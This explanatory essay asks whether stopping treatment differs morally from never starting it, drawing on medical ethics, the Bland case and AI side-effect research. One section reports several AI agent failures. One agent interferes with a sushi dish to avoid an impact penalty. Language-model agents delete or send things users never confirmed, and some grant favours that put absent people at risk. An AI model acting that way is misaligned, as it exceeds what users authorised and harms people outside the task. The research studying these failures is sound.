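# Is stopping a process already in motion different from never starting it?

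## The question and the distinctions it needs

Doctors can limit life-sustaining treatment by not starting it or by stopping it once it is running. In one case, a patient's lungs are failing, her doctor never connects her to a ventilator (a machine that pushes air into the lungs), and she dies. In a second case, the doctor connects the same patient but switches the ventilator off a week later, when her prognosis is unchanged, and she dies of the same lung disease. Writers on medical ethics use *withholding* for not starting an available treatment and *withdrawing* for stopping one the patient is already receiving. They disagree about whether the difference matters morally when the cases are otherwise the same.

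The disagreement matters in practice. *A costly separation between withdrawing and withholding treatment in intensive care* (Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2012) reports that about a quarter of patients admitted to medical intensive care units die, and that most deaths in intensive care follow an explicit decision to withhold or withdraw treatment. A similar question comes up in the design of AI agents, programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. An agent can decline to start a process or stop it midway, and researchers who want agents to leave their surroundings undisturbed have to decide how to treat each choice.

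### The equivalence thesis

The *equivalence thesis*, as Wilkinson and Savulescu state it, is the claim that withdrawing a treatment is permissible, other things being equal, if and only if it would have been permissible to withhold the same treatment. The thesis implies that the answer is the same for both decisions, but not what that answer is. Someone who believes that a patient ought to have a ventilator can therefore accept the thesis and conclude that withholding and withdrawing it would both be wrong.

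The thesis applies only "other things being equal", and a week of treatment usually changes something. If the patient's chances have risen sharply by the seventh day, her doctor has a reason to continue that did not exist at the start, which is consistent with the thesis. So is the case of a patient who wants to keep his implanted pacemaker. To withdraw it, a surgeon would have to sedate him against his will and cut it out, which is plainly worse than never having offered the device. Defenders of the thesis accept that such differences matter. The dispute is over whether stopping still differs morally from not starting when the prognosis, the patient's wishes and the physical effects are the same in both cases.

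A counterexample therefore has to be a pair of cases that are alike in every morally relevant respect except that treatment has begun in one of them. Withholding treatment in one case must be permissible and withdrawing it in the other impermissible, or the reverse. Wilkinson and Savulescu defend the thesis as always true, so one such pair would refute it. Most opponents look for a case in which a doctor may withhold treatment but may not withdraw it.

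Wilkinson, Butcherine and Savulescu (2019), in *Withdrawal Aversion and the Equivalence Test*, describe an invented case in which doctors act as though stopping treatment were different from never starting it. Paula is born at 23 weeks of pregnancy with roughly a 40% chance of survival and, if she survives, a 15–20% chance of severe neurological impairment. The labour is so fast that her parents have no time to think, and they ask for everything possible to be done. A week later, after thinking it over, they want intensive care to end. The doctors, whose estimates have not changed, explain that they would have agreed to withhold resuscitation at birth on these odds, but will not withdraw treatment now unless the odds become much worse.

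The doctors' refusal does not by itself refute the thesis, because they may be mistaken. Wilkinson and colleagues think they are, and use the term *withdrawal aversion* for a non-rational preference for withholding a treatment over withdrawing it. To use Paula's case as a counterexample, an opponent would have to show that her doctors are right to refuse, and that the reason is the week of treatment itself rather than something else that changed during that week.

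### Three questions about a process

Switching off a ventilator, letting a prescription lapse, lifting a plate from a moving belt and braking a runaway car all stop a process, but hardly anyone would judge them alike. It helps to ask who started the process, whether it helps or harms, and whether it runs by itself.

The agent considering whether to stop a process may have started it, or somebody else or nature may have. This affects what the agent owes. A driver who released the handbrake has a responsibility for the rolling car that a passer-by does not share, even if the passer-by also ought to help.

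Stopping a process rescues someone if the process is harmful, and takes something away from them if it is helpful. The ventilator case is confusing partly because it involves both kinds of process. The lung disease arose naturally, harms the patient, and advances without anyone's effort. The doctor started the ventilation, which holds the disease off. When she switches off the machine, she stops the ventilation and allows the disease to run its course.

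Some processes also need continued effort, while others do not. In one example from Frowe's *Killing John to Save Mary* (2007), Anna shoves a baby's pram so that it freewheels down a hill towards a lake. In another, she has to keep pushing it across a flat park to reach the lake. Anna can end the danger in the park by doing nothing more, whereas somebody has to run after the pram on the hill. The difference matters less for a bystander. Frowe imagines Betty, who watches and does nothing, and judges her conduct equally bad in both cases.

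The four examples come out as follows.

| Process | Who started it | Helps or harms | What keeps it going |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ventilator | The doctor or her team | Helps, if treatment is in the patient's interests | Power, and staff who monitor and adjust it |
| A drug prescription | The doctor | Helps, on the same condition | A new supply each time the old one runs out |
| A dish on a conveyor belt, moving towards a diner | The restaurant | Helps the diner | Nothing further from the agent |
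| A car already rolling | The agent, someone else, or a failed brake | Harms, if someone is in its path | Nothing further from anyone |

The dish comes from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a simulated sushi restaurant for testing AI agents. An agent crossing the room can avoid the conveyor belt, or step into the dish's path and knock it off before it reaches the hungry diner. Both the dish and the car will keep moving unless somebody intervenes, but intervening is meddling in the restaurant and a rescue on the road, because the two processes affect other people differently.

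The ventilator and the prescription both last only while other people keep providing them. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that receiving them gives the patient no claim to own the machine or future supplies of the drug. But someone has to turn a ventilator off, whereas a prescription ends when nobody renews it.

### Acts and omissions, killing and letting die

An *act* is something an agent does, such as pressing a switch. An *omission* is her not doing something she could have done. Withdrawing treatment can be an omission, and withholding it can involve an act. A doctor who lets a repeat prescription lapse withdraws a drug by omission. A doctor who writes a do-not-resuscitate order acts, and as a result her colleagues withhold treatment, an example from Bronner (2018), in *Two Ways to Kill a Patient*. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, most legal jurisdictions class both withholding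 and withdrawing as omissions, which is why many of them can permit a doctor to switch off a ventilator and still forbid a lethal injection. That classification may be wrong, but it would be a contradiction in terms only if "withdrawing" meant a kind of act.

To *kill* is to bring about a death, and to *let die* is to leave someone to a death that has another source. Philosophers dispute where the line falls. Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* explains that Philippa Foot, the philosopher whose 1967 article began the modern debate, drew it by the agent's relation to the sequence of events that ends in death. Someone who kills starts the sequence or keeps it going when it would have ended. Someone who lets die fails to interrupt it, or removes an obstacle that was holding it back. By this test a doctor who switches off a ventilator lets her patient die. The bioethicists Franklin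 Miller and Robert Truog disagree. They hold that switching off the ventilator causes the death because it makes the difference between life and death. They also point to an intruder who wants the patient dead and sneaks in to turn off the same machine. The intruder surely causes the death, so they ask how the doctor, who does the same thing, could fail to cause it. Bronner replies that the doctor and the intruder do different things. The doctor stops giving her own treatment, while the intruder prevents others from giving theirs, and on Bronner's account only the intruder kills. If that is right, ending a treatment can be either killing or letting die, depending on who does it.

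Calling an act killing or letting die does not settle whether it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives the examples of killing in self-defence, which can be acceptable, and failing to feed one's children, which is appalling although it is a way of letting them die. Rachels's *Killing and Starving to Death* (1979) went further, arguing that letting people die is just as bad as killing them. Rachels called this claim the "equivalence thesis", a name that writers on medical ethics later used for the claim that withholding and withdrawing treatment are morally equivalent. The two theses are independent. If withholding and withdrawing are both ways of letting die, a moral difference between killing and letting die does not create one between withholding and withdrawing.

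### Agents, rewards and side effects

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. The system, called an *agent*, is a program that observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a *reward*, a number by which its designers score its performance. Training makes the agent better at earning reward, but gives it no incentive to protect anything the designers left out of the score. An agent rewarded only for crossing a room quickly, for example, has no incentive to go around a vase in its path. Breaking the vase is a *side effect*, a disruption of the surroundings that the task does not require. Krakovna and colleagues contrast it with breaking eggs to make an omelette, which is also irreversible but is necessary for the task.

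Designers could write separate penalties for breaking vases, deleting files and so on, but in a varied environment the list would never be complete. A flat ban on irreversible changes would rule out making the omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. A more flexible option is an *impact measure*, a penalty subtracted from the agent's reward that depends on how far the world has moved from a reference state. If the designers weight it well, the agent loses more by breaking the vase than it gains by saving a few steps, but it still comes out ahead when it breaks eggs to make the omelette.

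Such a penalty measures how far the world has moved, so it needs a reference state to measure from, which researchers call a *baseline*. The obvious candidate is the world as it was when the agent began, and this works well in a room where nothing else moves. It goes wrong in the sushi restaurant. If the agent does nothing, the diner will eat the dish, which cannot be undone, and the agent will be penalized for the loss. The agent can avoid the penalty by knocking the dish off the belt. This is *interference*, in which an agent stops processes it did not start because the penalty counts their results against it. The designers never decided that agents should take people's food away, but choosing this baseline also settled whether the agent should stop such processes.

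The same worry now extends to language-model agents, which act by calling software tools. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, sort tools partly by whether a user can correct their effects later. A user can move a calendar event back but can't correct a sent email, because the recipients have read it, even though sending it only added one message to the mailbox. In their tests, a small model without the new training made 94 deletions and sends that the user had not confirmed. Actions like these leave nothing to stop afterwards, so the only decision is whether to start.

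Penalties also reduce useful work. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents could grant favours, some of which were traps that put an absent team at risk. A penalty on harmful favours cut the harm rate among the trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours the agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. That penalty covered harm to one known party. An impact measure is harder to get right because it has to detect disruptions that nobody thought to list.

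### Four views

Medical ethics has four main views on whether stopping treatment differs from not starting it. The American Medical Association holds that withholding and withdrawing treatment do not differ ethically, though they may differ emotionally. Others hold that stopping needs stronger reasons than not starting, and Ursin (2019), in *Withholding and Withdrawing Life-Sustaining Treatment*, defends clinicians who see a moral difference. Some doctors hold nearly the opposite view, that not starting can be worse, because a trial of treatment shows how the patient responds. McMahan's *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993) provides the basis for a fourth view, that the answer depends on who started the process and what keeps it going. On this view, a doctor and an intruder who flip the same switch may do morally different things.

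## The view that there is no difference in itself

The simplest argument for equivalence appeals to the patient's interests. If intensive care is in a patient's interests, a doctor who stops it wrongs her, and so does a doctor who never starts it. If it is not in her interests, neither doctor wrongs her. Wilkinson and Savulescu make this argument in general terms, and Wilkinson and colleagues apply it to Paula, the premature baby whose parents asked after a week for intensive care to end. People will disagree about whether life support is in her interests given her prognosis. But her prognosis has not changed, and together with her parents' considered wishes it supports the same answer at one week as it would have at birth. Her doctors would have withheld resuscitation if her parents had asked, so they cannot appeal to her interests when they refuse to stop.

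### Looking for a difference in Paula's case

The doctors might point to a difference in something other than her interests. Wilkinson and colleagues consider the outcome, the doctors' intention, the cause of death and the doctors' responsibility, and find no difference in any of them.

Paula will probably die without intensive care whether her doctors never begin it or end it after a week, so the outcome is the same. Their intention can be the same too, since in both cases they mean to act in her best interests and respect her parents' wishes. A bad motive, such as dislike of the family, could lead a doctor to switch off a ventilator or to refuse to connect it.

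Wilkinson and colleagues hold that Paula would die of extreme prematurity and failing lungs in both cases. Miller and Truog would object that switching off the ventilator is itself a cause of her death. Wilkinson and colleagues have an answer in their discussion of scarce treatments. Even if stopping causes a death more directly than not starting, they argue, an opponent still has to explain why directness matters. But someone who thinks that directness never matters will struggle to object to a lethal injection, so a defender of equivalence who opposes euthanasia has to insist that a doctor who stops treatment only lets the patient die.

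Responsibility is the hardest of the four to dismiss. Wilkinson and colleagues say that Paula's doctors are responsible in either case for making a justified decision. But a doctor might owe more to a patient she has begun to treat, and so need a better justification for stopping. Wilkinson and Savulescu reply that doctors often have strong duties to people they have not begun to treat. Suppose an emergency doctor is taking a medical history from a moderately ill patient when someone arrives in cardiac arrest. His existing duty of care to the first patient does not justify continuing the interview.

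The example shows that urgent need can outweigh an existing relationship, but not that the relationship counts for nothing when the needs are equal. In Paula's case, though, the doctors were advising her parents before the birth and were responsible for her in the delivery room before anyone put in a breathing tube. Putting in the tube therefore cannot have created their relationship with her.

### Two results that look absurd

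Wilkinson and colleagues also argue that a moral difference would have absurd consequences. Suppose Paula's ventilator is disconnected by accident. Doctors who believe they may withhold treatment but not withdraw it could feel justified in leaving the ventilator disconnected, although they would have refused to disconnect it themselves. Wilkinson and Savulescu make the same point about a power cut, and ask why a chance event should decide whether a patient dies.

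An opponent can avoid this result by saying that reconnecting the ventilator continues the old treatment, so the doctors must do it. But then the doctors must keep treating Paula even if they could stop without doing anything. The opponent can no longer explain the difference by saying that withdrawing is an act and withholding is an omission, because leaving the ventilator disconnected is also an omission.

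The second absurdity concerns timing. If Paula's parents had changed their minds in the delivery room just before the doctors inserted the tube, the doctors would have respected their wishes. A couple of minutes later, the doctors would have ignored the same request. Wilkinson and Savulescu describe a similar patient, Mr W, who has pneumonia and a rapidly progressing neurological disease. While his wife is telling a consultant by phone that he would not want intensive care, a junior doctor misunderstands an instruction and puts Mr W on a ventilator. The consultant had decided not to admit him but now feels unable to withdraw treatment, so Mr W receives intensive care because the phone call took too long.

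Small differences in timing sometimes matter morally. A buyer can walk away from a house a minute before signing the contract but not a minute after. This isn't absurd, because signing gives the seller a claim on her. The timing argument therefore works only if inserting a breathing tube is unlike signing a contract. Opponents of the argument need to explain what the doctor has undertaken by inserting the tube, particularly if he did it in a rush or by mistake.

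### Theo and scarce treatment

Paula's parents want treatment to stop, but equivalence is harder to accept when the family wants treatment to continue and it might still help. Wilkinson and colleagues' second case is Theo, a six-month-old with a genetic disorder. A very expensive drug in short supply might prolong his life, and the public health system provides it to a limited number of infants who have no other serious illness. Theo qualifies. A month after he starts the drug, he stops breathing and suffers a significant brain injury, so he no longer qualifies. If the injury had happened two months earlier, he would never have received the drug. His parents want him to stay on it, and his doctors are reluctant to take him off.

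The right comparison is between Theo and another infant who has the same disorder and brain injury but has not yet had the drug. Comparing Theo with his earlier self would not test the thesis, because his condition has changed since he started. If the doctors may refuse the other infant the drug, the thesis implies that they may also stop giving it to Theo. It does not imply that the criteria are fair, and someone who thinks them unjust can conclude that both infants should have the drug. Ursin objects that doctors who begin a treatment take on a responsibility they cannot simply give up. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that Theo's doctors were already responsible for him before the drug and would remain so after it.

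Wilkinson and Savulescu make the same point with two pairs of patients. In the first pair, Mr North and Mr South both need the last intensive care bed. Mr North would have a 50% chance of survival in it and Mr South a 90% chance, and the doctor gives it to Mr South. In the second pair, the doctor has just put Mr West, who has a 50% chance of survival, on a ventilator when Mr East arrives with a 90% chance. The doctor takes Mr West off the ventilator to make room for Mr East. In each pair, the man with the lower chance dies. The second decision will shock many people who accept the first, and Wilkinson and Savulescu consider five reasons for treating the two differently.

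One reason against withdrawing treatment from one patient to give it to another is fairness. "First come, first served" is a simple rule that spares doctors from comparing patients. But it favours people who can reach a hospital quickly, and it would keep a man with a 1% chance of survival in the bed while a man with a 99% chance died. A second reason is that doctors who withdraw treatment face a conflict of interest between their own patient and a stranger. Wilkinson and Savulescu reply that intensive care doctors already make such trade-offs when they refuse admission, and that a colleague who is treating neither patient could decide.

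Wilkinson and Savulescu also reject the remaining reasons. Doctors who ration by withdrawing treatment might discriminate against disabled or elderly patients, but they could do that at admission as well. Families expect doctors to consult them before withdrawing treatment, and may refuse to agree, whereas doctors often turn patients away without speaking to the family. Wilkinson and Savulescu think both families deserve an explanation and neither should have a veto, since otherwise patients with less articulate relatives would be denied treatment more often. Withdrawing treatment may also carry more legal risk, but that doesn't settle what the law should be.

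Most of these replies show that a worry about withdrawing treatment applies equally to withholding it. That supports equivalence, but it does not show that doctors should ration more by withdrawing. A reader who shares the worries could just as well conclude that doctors should ration less at admission. Some critics accept equivalence only where rationing is not at issue. Justice Everywhere's *Withdrawing and withholding treatment are not always morally equivalent* separates the older claim, about treatment that no longer benefits the patient, from the newer claim, about beneficial treatment that two patients need, and rejects the newer one.

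In 2020, when hospitals feared running out of ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic, Cameron, Savulescu and Wilkinson defended the newer claim in *Is withdrawing treatment really more problematic than withholding treatment?* They appealed to *temporal neutrality*, the principle that the time at which something happens cannot by itself make a moral difference. On this principle, Mr West gains no priority from having arrived first. Critics can accept this plausible principle and still argue that Mr West's claim comes from what the doctor did for him when he arrived, just as a promise made on Monday binds on Tuesday because somebody made it.

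Wilkinson and Savulescu think the strongest reason to apply equivalence to scarce treatment is that patients who stay in intensive care with little prospect of benefit occupy beds that others need. They estimate that if doctors in England and Wales decided to withdraw treatment one day sooner for a quarter of the patients from whom they eventually withdraw it, this would free about 2,000 bed-days a year. At an average stay of five days, another 400 patients could be admitted, and if intensive care cuts their risk of death by 25 percentage points, it would save about 100 of them. The estimate depends on the freed beds going to patients whom hospitals now turn away. Wilkinson and Savulescu do not want doctors to re-rank their patients whenever someone with slightly better odds arrives, because prognoses are too uncertain and constant comparison could harm care.

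### The four exceptions

The thesis holds only when other things are equal, and Wilkinson and colleagues name four ways they may not be. The first is a changed prognosis, which can be a reason to stop treatment as well as to continue it, since the patient may turn out not to be responding.

The second exception is the preference of the patient or family. Some people, often for religious reasons, would accept withholding treatment but not withdrawing it, and doctors should usually respect that. Wilkinson and colleagues limit this exception in several ways. Parents may not insist on treatment that seriously harms a child, since a harmful treatment is just as harmful after it has started. Strongly wanting a scarce drug does not entitle anyone to a larger share of it. And doctors may not impose their own preference for withholding over withdrawing on a patient who does not share it.

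The third exception is ownership. A patient would have more reason to complain if a health service took back his artificial leg or his spectacles than if it had never supplied them. This applies mainly to equipment made or adapted for one person. The fourth is bodily integrity, as with the implanted pacemaker. Wilkinson and colleagues do not extend this exception to removing a breathing tube from a sedated, unconscious patient, which is not invasive and might even be said to restore the body's integrity.

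The thesis has many exceptions, but it still has practical consequences. Wilkinson and Savulescu acknowledge that some doctors may think other things are hardly ever equal, in which case they could accept the thesis and never have to act on it. Mr W's case shows why they might think this, since his chances of surviving the infection were better once he had stabilised on the ventilator. But ownership and bodily integrity seldom matter in intensive care, and neither a changed prognosis nor a family's preference gives Paula's doctors a reason to continue, so according to the thesis they are making a mistake.

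The other version is logical. If defenders may count anything that follows from starting treatment as one of the "other things", no counterexample could succeed. The four exceptions are narrower than that, because each concerns something that can vary independently of whether treatment has begun. For example, an untreated patient's prognosis can improve, and a man can own an artificial leg he has never worn.

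A harder case comes from the physicians Daniel Sulmasy and Jeremy Sugarman, whose 1994 article argued against equivalence. Parents ask doctors to stop treating one patient, Prima, and treat another, Secunda, instead. As the paper *A Morally Permissible Moral Mistake?* interprets the case, the doctors could acceptably have followed the parents' wishes if they had heard them before choosing, even though those wishes were less than just. Now that the doctors have made a just decision to treat Prima, they should not reverse it for an unjust reason. So withholding treatment from Prima would have been permissible, but withdrawing it is not. The paper does not conclude that the equivalence thesis is false, and suggests that the case may instead be about when doctors should go along with other people's moral mistakes.

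Defenders could save the thesis by adding "a just decision already taken" as a fifth exception, but this would concede that starting treatment can change what doctors owe the patient, which is much of what opponents want. When Ursin raises the doctor's responsibility, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that starting the drug gave Theo's doctors no new responsibility, rather than listing responsibility as another exception. The thesis therefore has real content, but its truth depends on whether they are right about that.

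### Checks for doctors

Wilkinson and colleagues think that clinicians who feel a difference should revise the feeling. They use John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. They keep the principle that there is no difference in itself because they find the arguments for it strong, because bias may explain the feeling, and because acting on the feeling harms patients. The harm gives doctors a reason to resist the feeling, but it is not evidence that the feeling is wrong. They offer several practical checks for withdrawal aversion.

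A doctor applying the *equivalence test* imagines that a second patient will arrive tomorrow with the same illness, prognosis and preferences as the one she is treating. If she would withhold treatment from the second patient, she should be prepared to withdraw it from the first. Cameron and colleagues describe a similar case. John, aged 75, has been on a ventilator for two weeks with COVID-19, and his chance of survival has fallen below 10%. Donald, aged 73, arrives with a chance also below 10%, and the doctors refuse him intensive care for that reason. To be consistent, they would have to either reconsider Donald or consider withdrawing treatment from John.

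In the *"if I'd only known" test*, a doctor considers a single patient and imagines that she knew before treatment began what she knows now, including how the patient has responded. If she would have withheld treatment with that knowledge, she should be prepared to withdraw it. Theo's doctors would have to admit that they would not have started the drug if they had known about his brain injury.

The *escalation reversal test* is for treatment that comes in different amounts, and it has three steps:

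1. The doctor is unwilling to reduce the present level of treatment. She asks herself whether she would also refuse to increase it.
2. If so, she imagines that the patient is already at the higher level, and asks whether she would bring it down to the present one.
3. If she would not, she may simply be favouring whatever level is already in place.

Mr W's consultant is a good candidate for this test because he will neither take Mr W off the ventilator nor add drugs to support his blood pressure. If he would also refuse to stop those drugs once Mr W was on them, his choices follow the existing level of treatment rather than Mr W's needs. A consultant who thinks the ventilator is worthwhile and the drugs are excessive would be willing to stop the drugs, and so would pass the test.

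These three tests can reveal an inconsistency only to someone who already accepts equivalence. A doctor who believes that stopping treatment needs stronger reasons than withholding it will see no inconsistency in continuing to treat the first patient while withholding treatment from the second. The tests help doctors apply the thesis but give them no independent reason to believe it.

A *defined treatment period* changes the default. Doctors agree to treat for a set time, and treatment then ends unless they decide to continue. Wilkinson and Savulescu suggest 48 or 72 hours of intensive care for patients at high risk of dying despite it. Doctors can also set out at the start their goals and the signs that would lead them to stop. Opponents of equivalence can welcome this arrangement too, since a family that agreed to three days of treatment has less reason to feel that the doctors have broken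 a commitment.

### Professional guidance and the *Bland* case

Official guidance mostly treats withholding and withdrawing treatment as equivalent. Wilkinson and Savulescu cite a survey of guidelines and decision aids in which 28 of the 29 documents that addressed the issue described the two as ethically or legally equivalent. The American Medical Association advises doctors to discuss a trial of treatment in advance and to confirm that they may withdraw the treatment if it does not meet the agreed goals.

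The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, gives similar advice in *Treatment and care towards the end of life* (2010, last updated December 2024). It recognises that staff and relatives may find withdrawing treatment more distressing than not starting it, but tells doctors not to let that distress lead them to continue treatment of no overall benefit, or to avoid starting treatment that might help.

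When resources are scarce, the GMC also treats the two decisions alike but reaches a different result from Wilkinson and Savulescu, so equivalence is compatible with either result. It tells doctors not to withdraw or withhold treatment solely for lack of resources if doing so would put the patient at significant risk. It also says that decisions about access should ideally follow an agreed policy based on clinical need and capacity to benefit. If cost were the only reason to stop Theo's drug and stopping would put him at significant risk, his doctors could not stop it, nor could they refuse it to another infant in his condition.

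The leading English case is *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. Anthony Bland was 17 when a crush at the Hillsborough football ground cut off the oxygen to his brain. More than three years later he was permanently unconscious, breathing for himself but fed through a tube. His family and doctors wanted to stop the feeding. The Official Solicitor, who represented Bland, argued that this would be murder. The judges unanimously held that stopping the feeding would be lawful.

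Lord Goff reasoned that ending life support is, for legal purposes, "no different from not initiating life support in the first place". In both cases the doctor refrains from a step that might keep the patient from dying of an existing condition. The law treats this as an omission, which is unlawful only if the doctor had a duty to act. The court therefore had to ask whether continuing treatment was in Bland's best interests, not whether dying was. Since treatment could do nothing for him, the doctors had no duty to continue it. Lord Browne-Wilkinson added that once they reasonably concluded that invasive treatment did not benefit him, they also lost the right to continue it.

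Lord Lowry gave a practical reason for rejecting a "valid legal distinction" between never treating and ceasing to treat. The distinction would protect a doctor who refused to try, but not one who tried and stopped when the treatment failed. When Wilkinson and Savulescu quote him, they leave out the word "legal", which makes his remark sound more like a moral judgement than it was.

Lord Browne-Wilkinson accepted that removing a feeding tube or switching off a ventilator looks like an act. But a doctor could instead leave the tube in place and put no food through it, or fit the ventilator with a timer that someone had to reset every 12 hours and then not reset it. He thought the law should not make guilt depend on such "intolerably fine distinctions", and classed all these methods as omissions. Ventilators with timers do exist, partly for Orthodox Jewish patients, whose religious law is often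 read as forbidding doctors to intervene physically in a way that hastens death. Wilkinson and Savulescu use these timers to argue that calling something an omission does not make it innocent. They imagine a pump that injects a lethal dose of potassium every 24 hours unless a nurse deactivates it. Merely omitting to act would not excuse a nurse who let the pump run.

The judges did not claim to settle the moral question. Lord Browne-Wilkinson found it difficult to give a moral reason why doctors could let Bland die slowly from lack of food but not end his life with an injection. He also ruled out considering how to allocate limited resources when deciding what would benefit Bland, so the case offers little guidance on patients like Theo or Mr West, who might still benefit from treatment.

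In April 2020, the Medical Defence Union, which advises British doctors on legal risk, told them not to withdraw life-saving treatment that was in a patient's interests unless a court had first ruled the withdrawal lawful. But the British Medical Association saw no ethical difference between withdrawing and withholding treatment. Cameron and colleagues point out that if withdrawing is an omission, as the judges held in *Bland*, a doctor who takes a ventilator from one patient and a doctor who refuses it to another face the same risk of a homicide charge. Requiring a court application only for withdrawing treatment would push busy doctors towards withholding it, even when more patients would die as a result.

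## The view that stopping needs stronger reasons

Opponents of equivalence usually accept that some reasons justify both withholding and withdrawing a treatment, but think that withdrawing requires stronger reasons. Wilkinson and colleagues represent this view as two thresholds on a scale from weak to strong reasons against treating a patient. A doctor may withhold treatment once the reasons pass the lower threshold, but may withdraw it only once they pass the higher one. If withholding and withdrawing are equivalent, the two thresholds coincide. The dispute is therefore about cases that fall between the thresholds, and there are few of these if the thresholds are close together. An opponent could agree that a doctor may switch off the ventilator of a patient who will die within hours anyway, and still side with Paula's doctors.

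### Causation, plans and responsibility

In *Withholding and Withdrawing Life-Sustaining Treatment*, Lars Ursin concludes that withholding and withdrawing treatment are "not in general ethically equivalent". Wilkinson and colleagues answer three of his reasons, beginning with causation. Ursin holds that causing something differs morally from letting it happen, and he appears to regard withdrawing as an action and withholding as an omission. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that if withdrawing is an action, the many countries that allow it but forbid lethal injections must be wrong either to allow withdrawal or to forbid the injections.

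A country could escape that dilemma by classing both as actions and permitting only the first, on the grounds that a doctor has no right to continue a treatment the patient refuses or cannot benefit from. A different weakness in Ursin's argument is that withdrawing can be an omission. If Theo's doctors let his prescription lapse, an argument about active causation would give them no reason to renew it.

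Ursin also argues that withdrawing treatment restricts a patient's freedom more than withholding it, because the patient has "attached further activities and life paths" to it. Someone who has taken a drug for a year may have relied on it when going back to work or signing a lease. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that other things are not equal in such a case, so it does not refute the thesis. They add that neither an unconscious adult on a ventilator nor an infant like Theo has made plans because of the treatment. Besides, all rationing frustrates somebody's plans, and patients have no right to demand whatever they want from a publicly funded service.

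The first of these replies is sound, because patients can build plans around a treatment before it starts. Someone may move house to be near a clinic before being treated there, while a patient who started treatment this morning may have built no plans around it. The reply about unconscious patients is more limited, since some people live with ventilators for years. *Reverse Triage and People Whose Disabilities Render Them Dependent on Ventilators* (Emmerich and McConville, 2021) discusses the worry that hospitals might reallocate these people's ventilators. *Reverse triage* means taking a resource from one patient to give it to another with a better prognosis. A woman who has organised her life around her own ventilator can appeal both to her plans and to the exception for ownership.

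Ursin's third reason is that a doctor takes on responsibility by starting a treatment. Wilkinson and colleagues deny that Theo's doctors took on any new responsibility by starting the drug, but they allow that the argument might make sense in other cases. A specialist owes a patient a good deal once she admits him to her unit, even if she may have owed him nothing in particular when she only heard about him by telephone from another hospital. For Theo, they also suggest having a panel decide on funding, which could tell the family at the outset that the supply will continue only while he qualifies.

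That suggestion partly supports Ursin's view, because if announcing the terms in advance makes it easier to stop, then what doctors say at the start affects what they owe later. But doctors can take on or limit a responsibility this way without treating anyone. A doctor who promises a patient tomorrow's free bed has made a commitment before treatment begins, and one who offers three days on a ventilator has limited hers. The responsibility comes from the commitment, which doctors usually, but not always, make by starting treatment.

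Ursin (2019), in *Withholding Versus Withdrawing Treatment*, argues that medical guidelines should omit "theoretical equivalence" so that clinicians can discuss the difference between withholding and withdrawing treatment instead of learning to ignore it. Wilkinson and colleagues complain that he does not make clear what his view would mean in practice. They agree that current guidance wrongly suggests that all ethicists accept equivalence, but think guideline writers may still take a side on a disputed question.

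### Two patients and one ventilator

In *The Equivalence Thesis and the Last Ventilator*, McGee and Carter (2021) base their objection on the idea that a patient gains a claim to a scarce resource when doctors allocate it to her. In their summary for Justice Everywhere, they imagine two patients, A and B, who both need the last ventilator to survive.

| Scenario | Situation when the doctors must choose | A's chance of survival | B's chance of survival |
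|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | They have decided to connect A, but B arrives before they do it | 20–50% | 50–80% |
| 2 | They have already connected A when B arrives | 20–50% | 50–80% |
| 3 | A and B arrive together and neither is on the ventilator | 20–50% | 20–50% |

Someone might give the ventilator to B in both of the first two scenarios, withholding it from A in Scenario 1 and withdrawing it from her in Scenario 2. A defender of equivalence could treat the matching verdicts as evidence that withholding and withdrawing are morally equivalent. McGee and Carter answer that B's better odds may hide a difference between them. Even if withdrawing were somewhat worse than withholding, a large enough advantage for B could justify both.

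They therefore make the odds equal. Now it seems wrong to take the ventilator from A in either scenario, because she came first. The verdicts still match, but McGee and Carter argue that the two acts differ. Doctors can withdraw only what they have provided, so withdrawing the ventilator from A always reopens a decision made in her favour. Withholding it usually doesn't, because the doctors are usually deciding for the first time.

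Scenario 3 illustrates this. Neither patient has priority, so the doctors can toss a coin, and the loser has no complaint. Suppose A wins and they connect her to the machine. The odds are still equal, so they have no reason to undo a fair result by giving the machine to B. They could permissibly have withheld it from A before the toss, but they may not withdraw it now.

McGee and Carter think the two sides may have been talking past each other, and use a distinction from Heidi Malm to explain how. A *comparison case* compares two separate situations, one in which a doctor withholds treatment and one in which she withdraws it. In a *conflict case*, she has to choose between the two acts. Scenario 2 is a conflict case, because the doctors must either withdraw the ventilator from A or withhold it from B. When the odds are equal, they may withhold it from B but not withdraw it from A. McGee and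 Carter hold that defenders of equivalence have concentrated on comparison cases and missed this difference.

Whether the argument refutes the thesis depends on what protects A. In Scenario 1, the doctors have chosen A but not yet connected her, so she has a claim but no treatment. McGee and Carter judge that withholding the ventilator from her would be wrong if she and B have equal odds, so her claim protects her before treatment starts. Likewise, if A has won the coin toss and a nurse is still wheeling the machine to her bed, diverting it to B is as unfair as disconnecting A a minute later.

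A patient can also be receiving treatment without a fair claim to it. Suppose A's brother works at the hospital and connects her while the doctors are still tossing the coin, and B wins. Moving the ventilator to B would overturn no fair decision. McGee and Carter allow that an original allocation may have been unfair, though they expect it will typically have been fair. These cases suggest that the fair prior claim makes the moral difference. In the conflict case A has such a claim and B does not, so other things are not equal and the case does not refute the thesis.

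Still, a doctor can reasonably hesitate to withdraw scarce treatment, because doing so nearly always reopens an earlier decision. Wilkinson and colleagues tend to put this hesitation down to bias. How much the earlier decision should weigh is an open question. When the patients' odds are equal, it need only break a tie. McGee and Carter accept that saving more lives might override it when B's odds are better, so they could agree with Wilkinson and Savulescu that Mr West should lose the ventilator to Mr East. Paula's doctors cannot use this argument, since no other baby needs her ventilator.

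### Stopping as part of medical practice

Some bioethicists think it is a mistake to argue about treatment this way. Philosophers took the method from the debate about killing and letting die, where they compare two acts that differ in a single respect. The bioethicists accept the method for general questions about acts and omissions, and even agree that the bare difference between the two has no moral weight. But they deny that this result applies to withdrawing and withholding treatment, which only clinicians can do and which make sense only as parts of medicine.

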